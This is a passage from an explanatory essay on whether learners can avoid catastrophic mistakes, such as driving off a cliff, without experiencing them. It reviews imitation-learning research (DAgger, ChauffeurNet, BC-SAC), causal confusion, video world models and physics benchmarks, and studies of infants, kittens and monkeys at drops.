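*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit of eT² wrong steps per drive, and for long drives the sum above is about half of that. If e is 0.0001 and T is 1,000, the limit is 100 wrong steps and the sum gives an average of 50. About 90% of drives contain no mistake (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), while the other 10% go wrong at some point and never recover. A copy that recovered after each wrong step would average only eT, or 0.1 wrong steps per drive.

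Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering program on a human player's laps in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the game then puts it back in the middle. Adding more laps didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., they trained one program to copy another, and the copy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The original program always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings had no examples of Mario standing right next to an obstacle.

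### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a copy on the expert's recordings. The copy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the recordings, trains a new copy on all the data, and repeats.

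The extra cost is then at most about u·T·e, where e is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a step, u is about 1, and the bound in the earlier example falls from 100 to 0.1.

After 15 rounds of training, each one lap long, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the floating track. The human drove the first lap and the learner drove the other 14, which took about 47 minutes in total. Ross and colleagues don't report how often the learner fell on those laps, but even one fall every ten seconds would add up to only about 280 falls.

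DAgger therefore gives up behaviour cloning's zero failures during training to get examples of recovery. This is worthwhile in a game, where the kart goes back on the track. At a real cliff, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive even if an expert takes over, so u can be as large as T, and the limit is eT² again. An expert's labels can teach a car to steer back while it still has grip, but they can't help it recover after it has gone over the edge.

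### When recordings alone are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under some conditions, behaviour cloning can match methods like DAgger without letting the learner drive. The paper reaches this result by considering whole drives instead of single steps.

The reasoning is simplest for a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the driver's choices at least once in a fraction ρ of drives. The chance that n recorded drives contain no such departure is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, so the recordings soon rule out candidates with a large ρ. If training chooses among M candidates, then with probability 1 − δ every candidate that still fits the recordings has a ρ of at most

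log(M/δ) / n

With a billion candidates, 1,000 recorded drives and 95% confidence, that is about 2.4%. The length of the drive doesn't appear in the formula.

If the copy can lose up to 1 point at each step, it loses at most T extra points in a drive where it departs from the driver's choices. The average extra loss is therefore at most T·log(M/δ)/n, which grows in proportion to T instead of T². The older limit of eT² is still correct, but it is based on the error rate per step, e, which allows a chance of up to eT that the copy departs somewhere in the drive.

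The conditions are demanding because the candidates must include the driver's exact policy, and that policy must use the same rule throughout the drive. If it uses a separate rule for each step, log M grows with T and the advantage disappears. Quadratic growth can also return if the driver sometimes chooses at random. Foster and colleagues found that copies did no worse on longer tasks with a simulated walking robot or in the Atari game BeamRider, but the robot's demonstrator, at least, was a trained program. A human driver is less consistent and sees things that a car's cameras miss. Foster and colleagues still think that letting the learner act probably helps in practice.

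Even where the conditions hold, the result only limits how often the copy leaves the driver's path. It doesn't ensure that the copy can get back. Beside a cliff, leaving the path in 2.4% of drives could be far too often.

### Near misses made by editing

Engineers can also add the missing recoveries themselves. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network for Waymo, Google's sister company, on about 60 days of continuous expert driving without collisions. In simulated tests, a network trained only to copy this driving hit a car parked at the roadside about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

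The network's input was a simplified map seen from above, which is much easier to edit than camera footage. The researchers edited recorded paths by moving the car up to half a metre in each direction, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the edited paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. To keep the network from copying those parts, the researchers penalised any predicted position that overlapped another object or lay outside the road. For a random half of the training examples, they also switched off the copying goal, so the network learned from the penalties instead.

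Bansal and colleagues then started the car off-centre and at an angle on a curved road, in 20 variations. The plain copy never recovered. The network trained with edited paths but no penalties recovered in half of the cases, and the final system recovered in all of them. The final system also cut collisions with the parked car to 10%. It later drove a real car, although they say it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

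These near misses did no harm because they happened only in the data. But the researchers had to know beforehand that collisions and leaving the road were bad, and write penalties for them; the network didn't discover either danger by watching.

A network trained on recordings can also mistake the cause of an expert's actions. If it sees the car's recent movements, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. This works on recordings, where the expert has begun to brake, but when the network is driving, it never starts braking and so never stops. Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding the past movements in half of the training examples.

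A copy's accuracy on recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well it drives. The plain copy predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final system did, yet drove far worse. The imitation learner that Zhu and colleagues built in 2026 scored 85.4 on NAVSIM, but that benchmark checks planned paths against recorded scenes, so the score is weak evidence of how well a car recovers from its own earlier mistakes.

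### Adding a reward for safety

Waymo researchers later combined copying with trial and error. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their system, BC-SAC, learns from two goals at once:

(total reward in the simulator) + λ · (average log-probability of the human drivers' actions)

The number λ sets how much the copying counts. The learner picks up ordinary driving behaviour by copying, so the reward only has to cover safety. The reward starts to fall when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and falls further as the car gets closer. The learner can therefore lose points for going near an edge before it ever goes over. In a smaller experiment, this graded penalty led to fewer failures than a penalty given only for colliding or leaving the road.

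The table gives the share of scenes in which the car collided or left the road. "Hardest" means the 1% of scenes that another program rated most likely to end in a collision or near miss. Route progress is the distance the car covered compared with the distance the human driver covered.

| Method | Hardest scenes | All scenes | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
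| MGAIL: imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC: reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC: copying and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

BC-SAC's reward helped most where good recordings were scarce. In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. It also covered less distance, so some of the improvement may come from driving more timidly. Across all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, but the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be chance.

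Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each system by type. Only 2 of BC-SAC's failures involved driving off the road, compared with 8 of MGAIL's. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, another vehicle hit it after it had left the recorded route. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so real drivers might have avoided some of those collisions. All of BC-SAC's crashes during learning happened in simulation, and the researchers don't report how many there were.

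### Copying a video without its controls

All these methods require a record of the driver's actions, which most videos lack. An inverse dynamics model infers each missing action from the frames before and after it. In 2022, Video PreTraining (VPT) trained such a model on a small set of Minecraft games with paid players' recorded actions. VPT used the model to label a much larger collection of gameplay videos from the internet, then trained a policy on them by behaviour cloning.

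This model needs fewer labelled examples than a policy, even though it takes in twice as many frames. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*. Inferring an action is often simpler than choosing one. If the view swings to the left, the car turned right, whatever the driver's reason for turning. The action is also often less random once the next frame is known. At a fork, a driver might go either way, but the next frame shows which way the car went.

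Instead of labelling videos, engineers can pair the inverse dynamics model h with a video model v that predicts what an expert's next frame would look like. The combined policy is

π(a | s) = Σ h(a | s, s′) · v(s′ | s)

where the sum runs over the possible next frames s′. In other words, the system imagines where an expert would be next and chooses the action that leads there. Morin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited video and large enough models, this gives the same policy as labelling the videos. With unlimited labelled data as well, both methods end up with the expert's own policy, just as behaviour cloning does. They need fewer labels, but they don't add recoveries that the expert never had to make.

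The method may also be least reliable when things go wrong. On dry tarmac, two frames show how far the driver turned the wheel. In a skid, turning the wheel may hardly change the car's path, so the frames contain much less information about what the driver did.

A learner can even copy experts without a record of the controls they used. *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions* (Liu, Li and Zhao, 2025) introduced BCV-LR, which first infers latent actions from expert videos to stand in for the missing controls. It then acts for itself, compares its own known actions with the changes they cause, and learns which real action each latent action represents. That lets it copy the videos, and the improved policy collects better data for the next round.

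Liu and colleagues allowed BCV-LR 100,000 interactions per task, about as many as a learner gets in Atari 100k, and gave it no rewards. It beat the competing methods, including reinforcement learners that did receive rewards, on 24 of 28 simulated tasks. So video can replace the reward, at least on tasks like these, but the learner still has to act. Liu and colleagues don't report how often BCV-LR failed during those interactions.

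### Copying first, then practising

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov measured how much copying can reduce the practice an AI system needs. They used OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. They trained one version to copy 2,000 demonstrations, then trained a fresh version by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for choosing actions differently from the first. The penalty stayed constant for 100,000 steps, then fell to zero by step 300,000, so the first version guided only the early part of training.

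| Training | Steps of practice | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | None | 82% | 62% |
| Reward only | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| Reward only | 2 million | 92% | 77% |
| Reward, starting from the copy | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| Reward, with a penalty for departing from the copy | 1 million | 93% | 77% |

With the penalty, the learner matched the 2-million-step run after half as much practice. Continuing from the copy worked less well, and the difference was largest in the tests that Poyarkov and colleagues class as changes in action rather than in the image or the wording of the instructions. In these tests, the copy succeeded 46% of the time. A million steps of practice starting from the copy raised that only to 51%, whereas the version with the penalty reached 79%. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model trained closely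 on demonstrations becomes harder to change with rewards alone.

Training without guidance can also do harm. VPT's developers trained their Minecraft policy further by reinforcement learning. Without a penalty to keep it close to the behaviour it had copied, the policy improved at first and then collapsed.

Each attempt by the robot arm lasted 80 steps, so the million steps saved amount to 12,500 attempts. The reward-only learner's failure rate in familiar tests fell from 25% to 8% over its second million steps. If it failed about as often in training, the guided learner avoided between 1,000 and 3,100 failures. This is a rough estimate from one or two training runs per method, and every version started from a model already trained on a few demonstrations. Even with copying, the guided learner still needed 12,500 practice attempts of its own.

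## Can a learner foresee a fall it has never seen?

LeCun's driver knows what would happen if the car went over the edge, without ever having gone over it. A machine could learn this in two ways. Its recordings might contain falls, of other cars or of people and objects. Or it might learn enough ordinary physics, such as that things drop when nothing holds them up, to predict a kind of fall that its recordings don't show. The first way works only if other people's accidents are a good guide to the learner's own.

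### Other drivers' risk

Suppose a learner has footage of many cars passing close to a cliff edge. Of the drivers who go that close, 90% are experts, who fall once in 10,000 passes, and 10% are novices, who fall once in 100. (These numbers are invented.) The share of passes in the footage that end in a fall is

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900. A learner that drives like a novice and trusts this figure underrates its own risk about ninefold. More footage doesn't help, because the figure is already a correct average for the drivers who chose to go near the edge.

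Averages can mislead a planner even more when it compares two actions. Suppose 90% of the drivers in the middle of the road are novices, who fall once in 500 passes there, and the rest are experts, who fall once in 100,000. The average risk in the middle is then about 1 in 560, so the middle looks more dangerous than the edge. A planner that relied on these averages would steer towards the cliff, even though moving to the edge multiplies a novice's risk by five and an expert's by ten.

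Statisticians therefore distinguish seeing an action from doing it. P(fall | edge) is the share of falls among drivers who went near the edge. P(fall | do(edge)) is the share there would be if somebody sent drivers to the edge regardless of who they were. If the footage includes each driver's skill z, and skill is the only hidden difference that matters, the learner can calculate the second from the first:

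P(fall | do(edge)) = Σ P(fall | edge, z) · P(z)

P(z) is the share of drivers with skill z in the group the question is about. If the learner is certainly a novice, the sum has only one term, 1 in 100.

Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun (2026), in *Counterfactual World Models*, give two conditions under which recordings reveal the average effect of an action. The recorded actions must depend only on what the model can see, plus random variation unrelated to any hidden disturbance, and the recordings must cover the actions in question. An autopilot that steers a boat from the model's own camera, with some random variation, meets the first condition, but a skipper who feels a current hidden from the camera and steers against it does not. If the question is about hard turns, recordings of an autopilot that never turns hard fail the second condition.

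Engineers can check coverage by looking at the recordings, but they can't tell from them whether the skipper felt something the camera missed. Driving beside a cliff probably breaks both conditions, because good drivers feel the road's grip through the steering wheel, which a camera doesn't record, and hardly anybody turns towards the edge on purpose.

### The brake light

A system that copies drivers can also mistake an effect for a cause, as the Waymo network did when it learned to stop only if it was already slowing down. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem using two copies of a driving network. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking accurately. On the road,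 however, the first fails to brake when it should, because it brakes only if the light is already on.

The researchers reproduced this in Atari games by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, copies given the number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings kept out of training, but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's test in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's past path predicted the human's driving better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The number of collisions varied a lot for both networks.

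Their remedy is to train one network that works with any combination of its inputs hidden. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion for the 30 numbers that described a Pong screen. The network then plays whole games with different inputs hidden, and a simple regression estimates which inputs raise the score and which lower it. In two simulated control tasks, this method identified the true causes after tens of attempts. A competing method that also practises in the environment needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on one of the tasks.

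The learner couldn't tell from the recordings which inputs mattered, but it could find out in a few dozen trials, far fewer than LeCun's figure of thousands. In some of those trials, though, it acted on a wrong theory, and beside a real cliff any of those could have ended in a fall.

Other remedies replace the trials with human knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading input, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while performing the task.

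### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found that a learner can learn from recordings how to discover causes, which is more useful than learning a list of them. Their main test has five variables, A to E, and the links between them change in every episode. An expert first changes each variable in turn to see what it affects. The expert is then given one variable and makes whatever change raises it most. The learner trained only by copying recordings of this expert.

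D had no effect on E, even indirectly, in any training episode, but it had the strongest effect on E in the tests. The learner ran the experiments, found the new link, and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules based on correlation. A follow-up experiment showed that the learner had to change the variables itself during the test, since watching them was not enough.

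Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these properties. It could still solve tasks that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results are compatible with those of de Haan and colleagues because the recordings differ. De Haan and colleagues' experts already know what to do, so their recordings contain no experiments that could show whether the driver brakes because of the brake light or the pedestrian. In Lampinen and colleagues' recordings, the expert runs experiments, and the learner can repeat them before it has to perform. Passive training can therefore teach causal strategies if the recordings include interventions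 and their results, and the learner can intervene in a new situation.

The second requirement is the difficult one to meet near a cliff. A car could learn from recordings of driving lessons to test for ice by braking gently at low speed, but it can't safely test whether going over the edge is fatal. In Lampinen and colleagues' task, experiments did no harm and the expert tried every variable. Copying that habit in a car would be disastrous. In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the learner experimented only on those. A cue might also mark experiments as too dangerous to try, but the study didn't test that. Its systems had only a handful of variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect training that includes acting to produce more robust strategies.

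### What video models expect to happen

The other way to get this knowledge is from ordinary physics, which requires a model that has learned how objects behave. Researchers test this with pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, a method adapted from studies of infants. The model predicts what comes next, and researchers treat its prediction error as "surprise". It passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible video, so random guessing would score 50%.

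*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of V-JEPA, the predecessor of the robot-planning model V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes in which objects vanish, jump or change shape. On a separate IntPhys test that people had also taken, it did as well as they did or better on every property. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance.

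For the cliff, the tests of support and gravity matter most. On the GRASP benchmark, a V-JEPA model trained on instructional videos scored 98% on support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. On gravity, it scored 75%, compared with 55%. But on another benchmark, InfLevel, it did no better on gravity than untrained networks, within statistical error. It also showed no clear gain on collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect the model processes too few frames per second.

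The support result is good evidence that a model can learn from everyday video to expect unsupported things to drop. It is not evidence that a model can foresee a fall without having seen any, because instructional videos must contain plenty of dropped and poured things. The model had to apply what it learned from small, familiar falls to unfamiliar scenes, much as a driver who has dropped a cup can expect a car to fall off a cliff without ever having driven off one.

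Harder scenes exposed large gaps in models' understanding of physics. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,416 photorealistic videos with moving cameras, shadows and objects that pass out of sight. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it. The ball should bounce back if the brick is there and roll on if it isn't. Each outcome appears both with and without the brick, so a model can't pass by recognising odd-looking clips.

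| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set scores are each model's best over several settings, so they overstate how well the models perform. But the videos hide objects for longer than earlier benchmarks did, which tests memory as well as physics. None of the four principles in IntPhys 2 is gravity or support, so the low scores don't mean that the models would predict that an unsupported car floats. The scores are more worrying for a road where a parked lorry hides the edge for a few seconds and the planner has to keep track of the edge while it is out of view.

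Later work hasn't closed the gap. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of several video models and scored roughly 55% to 68% on the four principles. Because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, these scores aren't comparable with those in the table. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 works and concluded that world models that generate video learn which images tend to follow which, not physical laws. The common errors it lists include implausible collisions and different results from identical actions.

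Training on video from a child's point of view didn't help either. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance level. The recordings amount to 3% of the 16,000 waking hours LeCun counts by age four, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that more video might help. They also suggest that children may learn physics by relating what they see to their own movements, which video alone leaves out.

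The surprise score usually averages the error over a large part of the image or a long stretch of video, so a model can pass because something unrelated to the violation was hard to predict. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring the error only where and when the violation is visible. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) separates physics from memory by using only two frames, and one of its tests is whether the model predicts that an object will fall when its support is removed.

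### What would the other action have done?

A world model predicts an average over whatever it can't see, such as wind or a current. Balestriero and colleagues wanted to know what a different action would have done under the same hidden conditions. In their main example, a boat chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. Their method compares the boat's actual position with the predicted one, and assumes that the current would have pushed it equally far on another heading:

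estimate for a′ = actual outcome of a + prediction for a′ − prediction for a

where a is the action taken and a′ is the alternative. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* reports Balestriero's illustration with a river. A boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than predicted. To estimate where it would have ended up by steering right, the method takes the prediction for steering right and adds the same two metres.

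Balestriero and colleagues prove that a world model trained on ordinary recordings cannot answer such questions by itself, however much data it has, because each event happens under only one action. Suppose half of all cars leave the road in a crosswind if they steer straight, and half if they steer slightly left. The same gusts might push a car off the road either way, or each gust might do so under only one of the two steering choices. The recordings would look identical in both cases, so they can't show whether a driver who left the road while steering straight would have stayed on it by steering left.

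The method assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, so over a short time their combined effect is nearly the sum of their separate effects. The estimate's error, as a fraction of the disturbance's effect, then shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts that fraction to about a quarter.

In five simulated environments, the researchers asked a planner which action would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. With this method, the planner chose correctly in 35% to 69% of events. A planner that used the true simulator but didn't know the outcome was correct in 14% to 23%. The method also helped with later actions if the same fault, such as a miscalibrated motor, persisted. In those cases, success over three steps rose from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance changed at every step, the method helped little or not at all.

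A learner could use this method to learn more from a near miss. If a gust pushes a car half a metre towards the edge, the method can estimate that steering slightly further right would have sent it over. But the estimate gives only the car's position, so the model still needs information from elsewhere about what happens to a car with no road under it.

The method also fails in some of the conditions that make cliffs dangerous. Ice reduces the effect of the brakes rather than pushing the car with a separate force, so the effects of ice and braking don't simply add. Balestriero and colleagues list braking on ice as a case where their assumption fails. In a simulated robot hand with a comparable fault, the method explained only 6% to 11% of the variation in outcomes, while the uncorrected world model explained 41% to 42%. The method can also fail when objects make contact, such as when a ball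 hits a wall. All the tests were in simulation, and the method corrects one step at a time, so it doesn't predict the course of a long skid.

### Learning from accident records

A learner that has footage of real crashes doesn't have to infer a fall from smaller ones. Gandhi and colleagues recorded such footage by crashing a drone 11,500 times. A second drone of the same model could train on those recordings and learn to predict collisions without crashing.

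Crash footage also corrects part of the problem with the expert drivers. In the invented example, novices make only 10% of the passes near the edge but have 92% of the falls, so the footage mostly shows novices' mistakes, the ones a poor driver most needs to recognise.

Such a collection doesn't show how many times the same behaviour ended safely. Suppose a wobble near the edge comes before half of all crashes but occurs in only 1% of safe trips. If an engineer trains a model on equal numbers of crashes and safe trips, it will estimate a 98% chance of a crash after a wobble. On a road where one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, the true figure is about 5%. A car that acted on the 98% estimate would brake far too often. Engineers can correct the estimate if they know how common crashes are, but that requires records of ordinary driving as well.

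### From predicting danger to avoiding it

A model may recognise a danger without avoiding it, or avoid one it doesn't recognise. V-JEPA 2 scored little better than chance on IntPhys 2, yet a version with a predictor trained on robot movements picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials. The cup task also needs less memory, so a physics test and a control task can measure quite different abilities.

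Going the other way, a planner can have an accurate prediction of a fall and still choose it if, like the robot version of V-JEPA 2, it has no term for harm. To make such a planner avoid falls, an engineer could have it minimise

(cost of the route) + (cost of a fall) × (predicted chance of a fall)

A person has to set the penalty for a fall, as Bansal and colleagues did for collisions. The predicted chance of a fall also has to be right for the particular driver. Suppose a fall carries a penalty of 1,000 points and the route near the edge saves 5. The novice's true risk on that route is 1 in 100, which adds 10 points of expected loss, so the planner should reject it. If the planner instead uses the 1 in 900 from the footage, the expected loss is only about 1.1 points, and it will send the novice along the edge.

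## Do people and animals learn about cliffs by watching?

LeCun's argument assumes that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it. Psychologists have been testing babies and young animals at the edge of drops for more than 60 years, so we can check that assumption for the danger he used as his example.

### The glass cliff

A visual cliff is a table topped with a sheet of strong glass. On the shallow side, a patterned surface lies directly under the glass. On the deep side, the pattern lies far below, so the table seems to end in a drop. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described the device in *The "Visual Cliff"* (Scientific American, 1960). They tested 36 babies, aged 6 to 14 months. They placed each baby on a board between the two sides, and a parent called from across the glass. According to Academy 4SC's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, nine babies never left the board and 27 crawled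 onto the shallow side. Only three of those 27 also crawled onto the deep side.

Every other species that Gibson and Walk had tested also avoided the drop as soon as it could move about. Gibson concluded that the avoidance is innate, and it seems to be for some animals, such as chicks and goats, which need no practice. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that mice new to heights rarely climbed down from a platform more than 10 cm high, although most left one lower than 5 cm within half an hour.

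The human result is harder to interpret because all the babies could already crawl, so they might have learned to avoid the drop. Two of Gibson's former students, Schmuckler and Adolph, write in *How we know what babies know* that she eventually thought the babies had learned this.

Younger babies can see the drop but aren't wary of it, even after six months of watching the world. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which an adult held six-month-olds who couldn't yet crawl and lowered them towards the glass. The babies stretched out their arms to land on the shallow side but not on the deep side, so they could tell the difference, yet they landed quite happily on their bellies over the drop.

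### Babies with a joystick

Babies become wary of heights as they gain experience crawling. Among babies of about eight months, 35% of those who had crawled for an average of 11 days avoided the deep side, compared with 65% of those who had crawled for 41 days. Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, reported that time spent in a wheeled baby walker also produced wariness. A child with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness while he couldn't move about by himself.

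In these comparisons, babies who crawl early might also differ in some other way. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers randomly chose some babies who couldn't crawl to drive a small powered cart, which moved forward when they pulled a joystick. When an adult later lowered the babies onto the visual cliff, the drivers' heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides than those of babies who had not driven.

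The researchers explain babies' wariness of drops by their sense of balance, without assuming that they know about falling. When you move forward, the scenery at the edges of your view streams backwards, and your brain uses this flow to keep you balanced. A baby in someone's arms may be facing any direction, so the flow doesn't reliably match its movement. A crawling baby looks ahead, and over several weeks it comes to rely on the flow. At a drop, the nearest visible surface is suddenly far away, so most of the flow disappears and the baby feels unsteady.

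The researchers tested this in a small room with sliding walls. Babies who swayed more when the side walls moved were also more likely to avoid the deep side of the cliff. In the cart experiment, driving increased wariness only to the extent that it increased this swaying. Early results from another study also support the idea. Experienced crawlers were more likely to cross the deep side between patterned walls, which restore some of the missing flow.

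So babies can learn to avoid an edge without falling off one, as LeCun says people do. But they learn it by moving, and they may stop because they feel unsteady rather than because they predict a fall. The comparison group in the cart experiment didn't ride in the cart at all, so the result doesn't show whether the babies had to drive it themselves.

### The kitten in the basket

Held and Hein addressed that question in 1963 with ten pairs of kittens, in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*. Most of the pairs lived in the dark except for about three hours a day in the apparatus. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar, while its partner sat in a basket at the other end. The bar transferred the walking kitten's movements to the basket, so both kittens saw much the same stripes.

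On a visual cliff, the kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side every time. Their partners, which had been carried, chose either side about equally often. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens avoided the deep side too, so the impairment wasn't permanent.

In AI terms, both kittens had the same video, but only one had a matching record of actions. The carried kitten could move its legs inside the basket, but its movements had no effect on what it saw. Assran and colleagues' video model also lacked a record of actions, and they had to supply one with robot recordings before it could plan.

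Anderson and colleagues quote a different explanation from Walk, Gibson's collaborator, who thought that movement mainly serves to direct attention and contributes little in itself. A walking kitten has to look where it is going, whereas one in a basket can ignore the stripes. If Walk was right, watching might be enough for a learner that attends to the right things. The kitten experiment can't settle the question, because it used only ten pairs, reared mostly in darkness. Its results also may not apply to a teenager in a passenger seat, who has already spent years walking.

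### Babies at a real edge

Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, used no glass. She placed 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep and up to 90 cm wide, with a toy on the far side and an experimenter ready to catch them. On average, the babies had started sitting 104 days earlier and crawling 45 days earlier. Adolph measured the widest gap each baby could manage when sitting and when crawling, and classed any wider gap as risky.

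The babies judged the gaps well when sitting, falling on only 19% of risky trials, but they fell on 61% when crawling. Six tried every gap while crawling, including the 90 cm one. When a baby fell into a gap on its first attempt, the experimenter immediately offered the same gap again, and the baby went for it again 88% of the time. Seventeen more babies behaved the same way on a new apparatus.

A baby who understood that unsupported things fall should have held back in both postures. Adolph argues that babies instead learn how far they can lean before they lose their balance, and that they have to learn this separately for sitting, crawling and walking. In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) found the same pattern when babies start to walk, using a real drop of adjustable height. Experienced crawlers aged 12 months refused to go over high drops, but babies of the same age who had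 just begun to walk went over a 90 cm drop on half of the trials.

Babies' learning is very flexible within a posture. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) describes experienced walkers who wore lead-weighted shoulder packs. With heavy packs, they correctly treated slopes they could manage with light packs as too steep. Experienced babies also coped with slopes, gaps and narrow bridges the first time they met them. They had learned to do so from ordinary movement on safe ground, so their training data contained no cliffs.

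The 88% figure seems to count against learning by trial and error. The Q-learning program in the cliff grid needed only one fall to rank a fatal move below every safe one, and these babies didn't learn even that much. An adult caught them, though, and a fall that hurt might have taught them more. Adolph replies that most babies fussed when they fell, so they disliked it, and that falls at home didn't predict caution either. But none of the babies had ever had a serious fall, so we can't know from this study what one would have taught them.

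### Ten thousand falls in 98 days

Toddlers do fall thousands of times. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, filmed babies aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or one fall every 139 steps. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports 102 falls a day, which equals six hours at this rate. A toddler who fell that often every day would reach 1,000 falls in ten days and LeCun's 10,000 in 98.

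The recordings lasted only 15 to 60 minutes each, so the daily total is an extrapolation, but even at half that rate a toddler would fall 10,000 times in little more than six months. Toddlers survive this because they fall from a small height and because parents put gates across the stairs. Adolph describes the falls as usually inconsequential.

Babies fall less as they gain walking experience, but counting steps and falls can't show whether they learn from the walking or from the falling. The falls don't seem to teach them how dangerous a high drop is. The Psychologist reports a study in which Kretch and Adolph had toddlers decide whether to cross bridges over a small drop or a large one. The toddlers considered how likely they were to fall but not how bad the fall would be. They apparently haven't yet learned what LeCun's driver knows, that going off a cliff is far worse than going off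 a kerb.

### What others can teach

Watching can teach an animal that something is dangerous, sometimes very quickly. In experiments published in 1984, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues worked with young rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and weren't afraid of snakes. The monkeys briefly watched their parents, who had grown up in the wild, react with fear to real and toy snakes. Five of the six developed an intense fear of snakes without being bitten, and they still had it three months later.

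Later, Cook and Mineka edited videos so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to different objects. Monkeys that watched them learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not flowers or a toy rabbit. What they learned therefore depended on something they already had, perhaps an evolved readiness to fear certain things. A machine that watched the same videos would lack that readiness unless an engineer built it in. Humans may differ from monkeys here. *Fear in Infancy* (LoBue and Adolph, 2019) disputes the traditional view that snakes and heights are among babies' earliest fears.

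Human babies can also take cues from their mothers. In a well-known study on a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 cm, 74% of 12-month-olds crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none did when their mothers looked afraid. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out a serious flaw in that result. Of the 17 babies whose mothers looked afraid, 11 went past the edge before turning back, and would have fallen if glass had not covered the drop.

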